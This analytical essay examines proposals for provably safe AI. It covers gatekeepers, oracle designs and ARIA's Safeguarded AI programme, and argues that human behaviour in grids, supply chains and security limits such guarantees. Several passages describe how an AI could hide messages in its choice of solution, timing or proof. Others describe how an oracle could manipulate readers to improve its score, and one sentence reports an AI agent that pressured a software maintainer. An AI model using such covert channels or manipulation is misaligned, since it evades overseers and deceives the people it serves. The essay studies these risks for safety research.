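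A message's average effect does not bound its effect on any one person. Suppose a message shifts opinions by 2 points on average among 1,000 people. It may have moved everyone by 2 points, or it may have moved 20 people by 100 points and the rest not at all. If the specification says that nobody may move by more than 10 points, the message passes in the first case and fails in the second.

Suppose 50% of people donate without a message and 53% donate after reading one. The message may have persuaded 3% of people to donate and put nobody off, or it may have persuaded 50% and put off 47%. The average effect is 3 percentage points in both cases, but in the second the message changed nearly everyone's decision. Adding more participants wouldn't show which case occurred, because an experimenter sees each person either with the message or without it, never both.

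Rare harms are also easy to miss. If nobody comes to serious harm in 3,000 independent conversations, the harm rate is probably below 0.1%. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) note in *Human-AI Safety* that ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within about a year of its release. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 100,000 people harmed every week. The paper also cites a report of a chatbot whose dialogue fueled a person's thoughts of self-harm, which measuring the average change in users' opinions would not reveal.

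The AI in a persuasion experiment pursues the goal that the experimenters gave it. A worst-case analyst has to consider an AI that looks for the most damaging message for a particular listener, and no experiment could ethically test such an AI.

### Restricting what the AI can choose to say

A guarantee requires less psychology if the AI has almost no choice of message. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" in a comment on Ammann's essay. The AI must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets a formal specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and releases the solution only if the proof is valid.

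A correct solution can still carry a hidden message. Suppose an AI picks one delivery schedule each day from 1,024 that all meet the specification. Each choice can encode 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024, so in 30 days the AI can send 300 bits, enough for 37 characters of ordinary text. A truck driver would never notice the message, but another AI with access to the schedules might.

Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so each use transmits at most one bit. For the schedules, the company could ask for the cheapest one and specify a rule for breaking ties. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey through its choice of solution.

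Even one bit per use adds up, since an AI that could answer all of 300 questions might spell out a 37-character message by choosing which ones to decline. The AI may also be able to send information through the timing of its answers. If it can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments, the timing adds 10 bits to each answer. An engineer can close that channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time. The gatekeeper also has to keep the proofs away from people, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI could hide a message in its choice of one.

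These measures rely on logic and information theory, and they seem to offer the firmest guarantee available for a system that people consult. They limit the AI's influence over the answer, but they don't limit how the answer affects the person who receives it. Suppose a patient asks whether a DNA sequence contains a mutation that causes a fatal disease. Even though the answer is correct, unique and one bit long, it may devastate the patient. A proof that nobody comes to harm would have to assume that people can cope with any true answer to any question they are allowed to ask, and with any refusal to answer.

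A participant in a forum discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar objection. The stated aim was for the AI to influence people's minds only by achieving its agreed goals in the world. The critic replied that even then a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people indirectly, so this would be a weaker assurance than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Someone in the discussion also proposed training the AI to avoid solutions that encode messages. That might well help, but the proponent only expected it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and wanted an experiment to test this.

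The restriction also excludes most conversation. It allows factoring problems, which have one correct answer once the factors are in order, but not writing a letter of condolence, which has no formal specification, let alone a unique solution.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, is about AIs that only answer questions. If an oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it has a reason to choose answers that influence them. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts could cause a bank run by predicting one, and then be rewarded for the correct prediction.

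Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle writes its answer, such as a forecast of next week's traffic.
2. A random device erases the answer with a small probability q, before anyone sees it.
3. If the answer is erased, the oracle is later scored on how well the answer matched what happened.
4. If the answer is not erased, people read it, and the oracle receives a fixed reward of zero whatever happens.

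Write S(a, Y) for the score of answer a when the result is Y. The oracle's expected reward is then

q × E[S(a, Y) | nobody reads a].

This formula does not include what readers do, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the most accurate forecast for a world in which the answer stays secret.

But people read most of the answers and react to them. Suppose 62% of drivers would take the bridge if they heard no forecast. The counterfactual oracle outputs 0.62. If drivers react according to f(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p, as in the earlier example, 54% take the bridge, which is within the safe range of 40% to 70%. If they react more strongly, according to f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p, only 27% do, and the tunnel is dangerously crowded. The oracle's answer is correct in both cases, since it predicts what drivers would do without a forecast. The design removes an incentive to cause harm,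 but a proof about outcomes still needs a bound on f.

It also depends on the assumption that the AI optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that also optimized later scores could use today's published answer to make next week's traffic easier to predict. Engineers can choose the reward, but a neural network trained on it may pursue something else.

The design also scores few answers. With q = 1%, an oracle that answers 1,000 questions gets a score for only about ten. Many questions can never be scored. If nobody reads the answer to "How should I deal with my debts?", for example, there is no later result to compare it with.

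Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can transmit. If people write a list of eight possible answers and the oracle picks one, it transmits three bits. The writers have to make sure that none of the eight would do harm, so they need to understand how a reader would react to only those eight messages instead of every possible one. This makes the assumption about the reader small enough to examine.

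### Looking ahead in a conversation

A chatbot that gives open-ended advice can't work from a list of eight answers, so its safety proof needs a model of the listener. Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating the conversation as a feedback loop, the way control engineers treat a car in traffic. Each message changes the listener's beliefs and intentions, which the AI cannot see. The listener then acts, which changes the world and what the AI observes next.

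One proposal defines safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, such as avoiding bodily harm or irreparable financial loss. These needs are hard constraints within which the AI should pursue what the person values. This definition avoids part of the problem with "subverted", because the doctor and the fraudster can both change the patient's mind but only the fraudster causes a ruinous loss. However, it would still allow the AI to lie to the patient if the lie didn't threaten a critical need.

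Before the AI sends each message, their proposed safety filter checks whether the AI could still prevent every violation later on, whatever the listener does within the model. If not, the filter changes the message as little as possible. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" does no immediate harm, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave a minute later, so the filter changes the message to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

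Whether the new message is provably safe depends on how the child's behavior is modeled. The proof succeeds if the child always picks a bowl that fits the instruction, but fails if the child may not know which bowls are microwave-safe. The chatbot would then have to say "ask an adult to help you" instead. If the child may ignore that too, no message can be proven safe.

Bajcsy and Fisac write that an AI should keep people safe for "any conceivable human behavior". Taken literally, this would prevent the child's chatbot from saying anything. But they also describe how engineers make such problems manageable with an operational design domain, which states the conditions and behavior under which a system should be safe. For collision avoidance between aircraft, the domain limits each plane's thrust and its angle to the oncoming air. They acknowledge that very pessimistic limits make machines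 too cautious, and hope that generative AI, which imitates people increasingly well, can supply narrower limits. They see making such a model pessimistic enough, but not too pessimistic, as an open problem.

Limits taken from such imitations could be too narrow, because the digital twins described earlier varied less than the people they copied.

Worden would build the model of the listener from explicit facts and rules, because he thinks nobody can prove general properties of a network with billions of connections. In his design, the AI keeps a record of the "common ground", the facts that both sides of a conversation take as shared. If Ann says "he will come" and Fred is the only man in sight, Ann and her listener both record that she expects Fred. Each later statement adds to the record and depends on it for its meaning. Worden has written a working program of this kind, and reports that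 its mathematical theory can be used to prove that the speaker's and listener's records continue to match.

With such a record, the chatbot could check that the child knows what "microwave-safe" means before relying on the term. But the theorem covers a simulated listener who updates the record by the program's rules, and a real child may nod without having understood.

Worden acknowledges that his world model would have to predict what users think, which is difficult because even people do this unreliably and the AI will often have little evidence about a particular user. Users also tend to believe that a chatbot has feelings and intentions. Worden considers this belief false and does not know how the world model should handle it. He thinks some cases are clear, such as when a user appears to be in a dangerous state of mind. For the rest, he suggests using broad probability distributions,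 which would make the guardrail block more messages.

Even a perfect record of the common ground would describe only what the listener understands, so it could not predict what the listener will do. A fraudster and a victim can agree on what every word in an offer means, and the fraud depends on that agreement. To prove that the victim keeps their savings, a verifier would also need a limit on which offers the victim will accept.

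## Who proposes keeping guaranteed-safe AI away from social modeling, and why?

Some of the people who developed guaranteed-safe AI agree that it suits chatbots badly and would use it for other things. They differ on which part of the problem to leave out. An early plan by Dalrymple leaves human values out of the safety specification but keeps people in the world model. Later proposals favor devices or industries where engineers need to know less about people.

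### Safety without a theory of values

David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, writes online as davidad. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, set out a plan for getting humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development, leaving the question of what people ultimately value for later. Its safety specification rests on what he called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features, each of which gives a possible future in the world model a score of zero or below, such that:

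- if every score is close to zero, humanity very probably avoids extinction and comparable catastrophes
- available technology can very probably keep every score at zero.

Dalrymple has compared this to protecting people's hearing. Nobody needs to understand music to do that, because it is enough to keep the sound below 80 decibels. If L is the loudest level at a concert, the feature could be

min(0, 80 − L).

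A concert that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0, and one that peaks at 95 scores −15. A verifier can check these scores without data on whether the audience enjoyed the music.

For humanity as a whole, Dalrymple hoped that the boundaries of agents could serve the same purpose as the decibel limit. Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress on defining such boundaries mathematically. One candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an agent's inside from its outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. A person's blanket would be roughly the skin and the senses. Violence and infections cross it, but cancer develops inside it, so Dalrymple expected an AI with this specification to protect people from murder and pandemics but probably not from cancer. He wanted a rule that requires much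 less than everything humanity would endorse on reflection but still implies "don't kill everyone".

He also proposed scoring an AI guardian by its worst-treated citizen. Suppose 999 people have a score of 0 and one has a score of −10. The average is −0.01, which looks almost perfect, but the minimum is −10. If the specification uses the minimum, the contentment of many people can't offset harm to one.

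The hypothesis makes the specification shorter, but the world model still has to include people. To prove that an AI's plan leads to no violence, a verifier has to know how people will react to it. Dalrymple therefore needed a second hypothesis, that researchers can train a world model that describes the critical dynamics accurately enough and that human experts fully understand. He also wanted the specification to guarantee a minimum of good outcomes, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. That is easy to state, but proving it would require a model of jobs and prices, which economists have a poor record of forecasting.

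Critics found boundary rules too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The rules would forbid surgery, which cuts through a patient's boundary but does good. They would also allow an AI to run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, then stop maintaining it and let everyone die without touching anyone. A defender replied that the patient consents, and that an AI that breaks a promise of support steals from the people who relied on it. These replies may fix the rules, but a verifier would then have to recognize consent and promises, which are much harder to define than a blanket of variables. A third example was killing Hitler in 1940. The defender considered minimizing the net number of violations, but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism.

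It is also unclear how long such a rule would have to last. Two researchers who explained the plan in 2023 reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Dalrymple suggested in his post that the AI's top-level policy might run for "some number of decades".

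Another commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in the world model's sets of probability distributions. A set must be wide enough that a hostile AI's plan fails under at least one distribution, yet narrow enough that some useful plan passes under all of them. The commenter argued that if such a set is possible, a toy example should show it, and Dalrymple reportedly agreed. This is the same problem of vacuous guarantees, and leaving out human values does not solve it.

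### Devices that check a list

In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for building provable safety into the machines that a dangerous AI might try to use, such as DNA synthesizers. Omohundro explains the design in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A group such as a biosafety board decides which DNA sequences are safe and lists them. A gatekeeper then blocks any order for a sequence that isn't on the list. Engineers only have to prove that nobody, including a powerful AI, can get an unlisted sequence past the gatekeeper.

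A proof about the software is enough if attackers can reach the machine only through its digital connections. If they can open the case, engineers also need a model of the hardware and the attacks it must withstand. They don't need a model of the human body or the customer's intentions in either case, because the board has already made those judgments. The proof remains correct even if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, and it does not cover a customer who joins two approved fragments at home.

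Omohundro claims that an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem that people want solved. That seems too broad, because nobody has a formal specification for a good school or a fair divorce. His example of chip design works because engineers decide what goes on the chip and follow design rules that make its behavior predictable.

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof only of what is true in every world that the axioms allow. It therefore doesn't support another argument for the approach, which is that every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. A recipe app may in fact be harmless, but no proof of that exists if the axioms allow a user to start a kitchen fire.

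### Averages that hide individuals

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the clearest rule about where to use the method. She thinks it best suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Her examples include managing electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless something like the law of large numbers can "reliably" average their choices out. She also doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

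An invented example shows why the law of large numbers helps. Suppose a grid supplies a million homes, and each has a 2% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at any given moment. The expected demand from kettles is 40 megawatts. If the homes act independently, the standard deviation is only 140 kettles, or about 0.3 megawatts. An operator with 42 megawatts available will almost never run short, even without knowing anything about a particular home. A generator for a single home can't rely on averaging, so it needs the full 2 kilowatts, which is 50 times the home's average demand.

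The word "reliably" matters because people don't always act independently. If an extra 5% of homes make tea at half-time in a football match, demand rises by 100 megawatts, far more than the operator's margin of 2 megawatts. Inflation also results from millions of separate decisions, but the Bank of England still forecast it wrongly when shocks affected almost everyone. A large population is therefore not enough to bring a problem within Ammann's rule.

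The law of large numbers also describes totals, while a specification may protect individuals, as with Dalrymple's score for the worst-treated citizen. A grid operator can predict total demand very accurately and still cut off a house where someone depends on a ventilator.

Grids also suit the method because an operator can often fall back on a simpler controller. Ammann describes a "black-box simplex architecture", in which an advanced AI controls the system only as long as a conservative backup could still bring it back to safety. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the AI is safe in general, and may need to check only about two steps ahead. If it predicts that the AI is about to take the system beyond recovery, the backup takes over. The backup must be able to undo what has happened so far, which it can't do once a person has read a message.

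### What ARIA chose to fund

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, turned these ideas into a program. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's first thesis, explains what ARIA wanted to fund and why. Dalrymple aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain, that AI with quantitative safety guarantees could outperform existing operations. He wanted a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

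Two of his criteria for choosing domains would, if applied strictly, exclude most of social science. A domain should be "known in principle", meaning that the main difficulty is not a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in starting conditions don't lead to very different results.

Dalrymple read them less strictly. His list of possible domains includes electricity grids, telecommunications and supply chains, but also robots in human environments, infectious disease under various interventions, and even the weather, the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions. He also wanted models of different domains to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for power in a model of the grid. In a footnote, he explicitly warns that the parameters and structure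 of models of crime and social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice, even when the models are fully transparent. The first thesis therefore favored domains that are easier to model, but it did not exclude modeling people.

The program changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple attributes the change to the speed of AI progress in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the program. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose nobody, because general-purpose models kept exceeding his expectations and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA canceled the selection and decided to expand its toolkit for mathematical modeling and proof checking.

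His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said he was moving toward such applications because he now expected AI to change society sooner, so the program had to have an effect sooner, and because developers get feedback faster in information technology. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems carrying out long research projects.

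By May 2026, Nora Ammann was the program's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to the toolkit. She adds another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would focus on making society more resilient. Neither she nor Dalrymple mentions the difficulty of modeling people as a reason for the change.

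The new thesis starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and a method that has already worked on a small scale. A US defense research program called HACMS showed that formally verified software, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers. One test system was a helicopter that could carry a crew. But the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes AI can change this.

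But cybersecurity is only the first step. Her longer list includes epidemiology and robots in human environments, and the thesis adds macroeconomic modeling, which was not on Dalrymple's list. She aims to make scientific models of this kind easier to audit and combine, which may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". In these cases she does not aim to certify an AI that acts on its own.

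Ammann doesn't define consistency in detail, but a verifier could, for example, prove that the healthy, infected, recovered and dead people in an epidemic model always add up to the initial population. It could also prove that the epidemic model and the power-grid model assume the same number of people at home. Such checks would catch real mistakes, but they would not have shown how quickly British companies would pass on higher costs in 2022, because a model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong about people. If ARIA settles for consistency in macroeconomics, it will get better models but not the safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues defined.

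### Feasible in one place, needed in another

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but he doesn't believe the program's core claims. Commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he objects that advocates limit their feasibility arguments to well-understood, closed domains that exclude natural language, yet justify the need for guarantees by pointing to current or near-future AI. He accepts that different advocates often make the two arguments, but still finds the mismatch frustrating.

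Ammann makes both arguments in the essay he was commenting on. She wants to contain AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology, but she excludes chatbots from the method. These positions are compatible if people stop talking to such systems and receive only outputs that a gatekeeper has checked. But then the method makes one use of a dangerous AI safe and doesn't stop another company from selling the same AI as a chatbot.

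Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that aren't vacuous. That goes too far as a general statement. Engineers already use limits on how fast people walk to decide how far to place a light curtain from a machine, although those limits are conventions, not laws of nature. His claim is much stronger for human psychology, because nobody in this debate has offered such a limit for it.

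He likes the idea of monitoring a system for anomalies while it runs, but says this would be pointless if its developers really believed they had a guarantee. This objection is unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is. Still, the word "guaranteed" prompts the objection. One supporter who works on the approach sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and suggests that the name is a misnomer if others see it the same way.

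Hatfield-Dodds calls the program "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old, that they knew of no researcher who had promised significant projects in 2024, and that the work ARIA was funding should serve as a test. ARIA's program runs until the end of 2027. As of May 2026, it had allocated all its funding for the toolkit but not all its funding for applications.

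In his 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts the method even in physical domains. He does not expect provably safe DNA synthesizers, because he thinks predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. He also says most advocates believe they can effectively guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI software in the physical world.

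Martinez Suñe calls that description inaccurate and unfair because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. He is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which accepts a proven limit on the probability of failure.

Dickson's argument about viruses is also weaker than it looks, because a safety test does not have to predict exactly what a virus will do. Omohundro's gatekeeper only checks a list, and the protein test described earlier rejects everything that might enter a human cell. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but representing it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound, so it shows that engineers can simplify a problem successfully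 but not that they can prove the result safe.

### How much useful work is left?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a narrow method can be very valuable. It does not give a figure for the share of economically valuable work the method could cover, which one commenter asked for.

Ammann first argues that the process for producing applications may be general even if each application is narrow. AI assistants could help experts write world models for one industry after another, and people would audit the results. This is plausible for industries that resemble a grid. But each new industry needs a world model that somebody can justify, and writing models faster doesn't help if nobody knows how the people in that industry will behave.

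Her second argument is that proofs could help secure infrastructure. An AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof that a program has no exploitable bugs helps only defenders. Securing power and water systems this way would limit what a hostile person or AI could do. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda, though it can be part of one. Another commenter replied that the two are inseparable, because a hostile government could steal a powerful model from a company with poor security. That is a good reason to fund the work, but the proof would guarantee nothing about the AI itself, only about the software under attack.

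The third argument is that proofs help rivals cooperate. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train an AI. A proof that a data center has stayed below the limit would let each country check the other without trusting it, and cryptographic methods could keep the rest of the data center's work secret. Test results are harder to share because an outsider often needs sensitive information to judge them. Both countries would still have to be sure that the proof describes the real hardware and that nobody has tampered with it.

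The first ARIA thesis comes closest to putting a percentage on the value of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple hoped for a path that would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI along the way. He used a simplified game between rival developers to work out when they would agree to follow it. In his diagram, he assumes that people currently expect guaranteed-safe AI to take 30 years and capture 3% of that value, and that after a successful program it would actually take 10 years and capture 20%. Even at 20%, a developer that kept to guaranteed uses would give up four fifths of the profit in the meantime, so it would probably keep to them only if its rivals did too. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely than when the program began.

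## Do people stay out of the domains chosen to avoid them?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested using it for electricity grids, supply chains, DNA synthesizers and secure software. Engineers understand the equipment in these domains well, but people still use the electricity, order the goods, decide what a synthesizer may make and hold the passwords. A proof can do without a theory of their behavior only if something else limits what they can do or how much their actions matter.

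### A million households that act like a hundred

On a grid, averaging is supposed to provide that limit. Suppose each of n households has a demand with standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, one household's demand tells you nothing about another's, and if r is 1, they rise and fall together. The variance of the average demand is

s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

The first term shrinks as the number of households grows, but the second stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of the average for s = 1 kW.

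| Households | r = 0 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 kW | 0.330 kW |
| 1,000 | 0.032 kW | 0.105 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 kW | 0.100 kW |

A correlation of 0.01 hardly matters for ten households, but for a million it raises the standard deviation of their total demand from 1 MW to 100 MW. Their average demand is then as unpredictable as that of 100 independent households.

A correlation as small as 0.01 is almost impossible to detect from any two homes. An engineer would need about 40,000 independent readings from both to distinguish it from zero, which is over four years of hourly data. The engineer could detect it much sooner from total demand, but only if whatever makes people act together has already happened.

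### Football and cheap electricity

Television can make many people act at the same time. NESO (2026), Britain's grid operator, reports that electricity demand jumped by 2,800 MW after a missed penalty in England's 1990 World Cup semi-final, the equivalent of more than a million kettles. Demand rose by 1,300 MW at half-time in the Euro 2024 final. RenewEconomy's *Half-time and hydration breaks lift grid demand in England and Norway* describes a jump of 612 MW just before extra time in a 2026 World Cup match, based on one analyst's reading of the grid data.

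The surges have shrunk partly because people watch in different ways. National Grid ESO's *It’s coming ohm* explains that viewers who watch online or on demand no longer share a single end time. Operators also know when a match starts, so they can have batteries and pumped hydro storage ready. They need to know how many people might want tea at once, but not why. Past matches suggest an upper limit on that number but don't prove one.

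Electricity prices can lead people to use power at the same time every night. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (2024), Bailey, Brown and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 202 electric cars in Alberta to three groups. Owners in one group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during off-peak hours. Owners in another earned the same rate for all home charging but let software choose the times. The control group received no incentive. The researchers then divided the cars into sets of about ten and calculated the load as if each set shared a local transformer.

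| | Off-peak price | Software schedules charging |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours, compared with before | −70% | −66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours, compared with before | +133% | −20% (not statistically significant) |
| Average maximum demand, compared with the control group | +24% | −17% |

The lower price moved charging out of the evening, but many cars then started charging at 10 p.m., when the off-peak period began. The new price changed the correlation, so an engineer relying on an earlier measurement would have used an outdated figure, which is the problem described in the Lucas critique. The effect may be stronger on a real street, because neighbors probably have more similar habits than the owners in these artificial groups.

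British data suggest the same. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, fed charging records from 96 homes into simulated local networks. Smart chargers that followed a cheap night rate created a new peak at around 1 a.m., which exceeded the evening peak once about 30% of homes had an electric car. The new peak occurred because the cars charged at the same time, and their location on the network made little difference.

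Synchronized charging could also affect the national grid. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric cars by 2035. If just 2% of their 7 kW chargers switched on at once, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. Sygensys develops products to address this problem, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the risk, but the arithmetic is correct. The report lists a change in the electricity price, a software error and a malicious actor as possible causes of such a jump.

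Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* deal with this by requiring chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start or change their charging rate. Engineers chose the distribution of these delays, so they don't have to estimate it from people's behavior. If the delays are spread evenly over ten minutes, a 3.6 GW jump in demand becomes a rise of 360 MW a minute.

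But the full 3.6 GW still arrives, and owners may cancel the delay. Energy Innovation Basecamp's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, a problem statement from Britain's network companies, says the companies will need another solution as demand for charging grows. A proof that relied on the delay would need limits on both how many chargers are waiting and how many owners cancel the delay.

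### Orders that grow on the way to the factory

In a supply chain, people's decisions can amplify a change in demand instead of averaging it out. The management researcher John Sterman showed this in 1989 with a board game about selling beer. Four players ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each saw only the orders from the next player down the chain, and deliveries took weeks. Customers bought 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

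In the 11 teams Sterman analyzed, the factory's production orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than 8. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a good ordering rule would have produced. Sterman's estimates suggest that players took into account only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

Suppose a manager is 4 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the manager orders 4 extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, 16 extra cases are on the way. The manager then cuts orders sharply, so the supplier sees a boom followed by a collapse.

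A proof could allow for this by letting each manager order any amount, but the factory would then need unlimited capacity. Software could instead place the orders at every stage. If it ordered exactly what customers bought, the factory would never have to produce more than 8 cases a week, though stocks would run down while deliveries caught up. But one AI system rarely controls a whole supply chain, so the guarantee would still need a limit on other companies' orders.

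Customers can also change their behavior at the same time, as when they rushed to buy household supplies in March 2020. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith studied British shopping records and found that the surge came mainly from more households than usual buying the same products, not from people hoarding huge amounts. The average amount bought per trip rose only slightly.

A shop can run out of toilet paper even if nobody hoards. Suppose a town has 10,000 households, and each has a 5% chance of buying one pack on a given day. On average, 500 households buy, and if they decide independently, 600 packs will almost always be enough. If a rumor raises the chance to 8%, about 800 households try to buy and the shop runs out. A limit of one pack per customer wouldn't help, because each household is already buying only one.

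The shop could guarantee a pack for every household by stocking 10,000 packs, 20 times a normal day's sales. That would be excessive for toilet paper but might be sensible for a vaccine. Ammann lists vaccine and drug supply chains as possible applications of ARIA's program. For a medicine that spoils quickly, the guarantee would have to include an assumption about how many people will ask for it. That number may rise if an AI system publishes a forecast of a shortage.

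### What a proof about a DNA synthesizer leaves out

Omohundro's gatekeeper blocks any DNA sequence that isn't on an approved list, so a proof about it holds no matter what customers order. Refusing is also fairly safe when something is unclear, though it can delay useful research.

People still have to make the decisions that the proof doesn't cover. Experts have to keep revising the list as biology advances. Suppliers have to judge whether customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. Governments have to decide whether to require every manufacturer to install a gatekeeper, then check that manufacturers comply.

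Averaging doesn't help with these decisions, because a single serious mistake may be enough to cause a disaster. A guarantee that nobody uses synthesized DNA to cause an epidemic would need assumptions about the experts, suppliers and regulators, as well as the proof about the machine. A bound on the machine's behavior is still valuable, because the remaining assumptions concern fewer people, and others can check their work.

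Some advocates imagine a larger defense in which laboratories develop antibodies against potentially dangerous proteins, synthesizers reject sequences for which no antibody can be found, and a monitoring system detects threats that get through. This would make a single mistaken approval less dangerous. But it would also require hospitals to give out the antibodies in time, patients to accept them, and public health agencies to act on the alarms. The world model would then include much of the behavior that made epidemics hard to forecast.

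### Correct software and deceived staff

The proof for seL4, the kernel that withstood attacks in the HACMS tests, shows that the kernel's code meets its specification, assuming that the hardware works. An attacker should therefore find no programming errors in the verified code. But if an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, the software will still let the attacker in, as specified.

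The deceiver may also be an AI. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that had pressured a software maintainer.

Engineers can assume that deception will sometimes succeed. They model an employee's actions as nondeterministic and prove, for example, that no single account can release customers' data, whatever its owner does. The proof doesn't require an estimate of how gullible people are. If every release needs approval from two employees, the data are safe as long as an attacker can't deceive or bribe both.

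The chance of deceiving both depends on correlation, as demand on a grid does. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of falling for a particular message. If they decide independently, both fall for it once in 10,000 attempts. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.1, the probability is

0.01² + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Colleagues who had the same training and trust the same manager may well make the same mistake. Requiring a third approver helps less than it seems to if that person works in the same office.

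People also have to check what the proof assumes. Ammann expects that as proofs become larger and easier to produce, people's trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help people audit these. An attacker who gets a false assumption past the auditors doesn't have to find a flaw in the proof.

### Demand, operators and adversaries

In these four domains, people are sources of demand, operators who run or oversee the system, and adversaries who try to defeat it. No single protection works for all three roles.

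Physical limits on demand are reliable but often too loose. A home with a 100-amp main fuse can draw about 23 kW at 230 volts, so a million of them could draw 23 GW, more than any operator would build for them. A capacity margin is cheaper, but its size depends on the assumed correlation between households. In the example of a million households, a margin of three standard deviations is 3 MW if households act independently and 300 MW if the correlation is 0.01. The guarantee should therefore include the assumed correlation and what might raise it, such as a new tariff.

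When demand exceeds the margin, a grid can automatically disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Over a million British customers lost power in August 2019 after a sudden loss of generation. Sygensys points out that operators can't hold enough reserves for every possible event, so regulations list the severe failures that a grid must survive without a blackout. Disconnecting customers can support a guarantee that the grid won't collapse, but then no one can guarantee that every home will have power.

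Task models can cover a limited number of operator errors, and a backup controller can help when operators make more. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. The backup has to work even if the operator has not noticed the problem. It also needs a safe state to return to, which a grid controller may have but a hospital that has run out of a drug does not.

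Capacity margins do little against adversaries, who look for whatever the margin leaves out. Limits on what any one person can make a machine do are more useful. Monitoring helps if someone can still undo the damage. A company can close a stolen account, but it can't recall data that an attacker has already copied.

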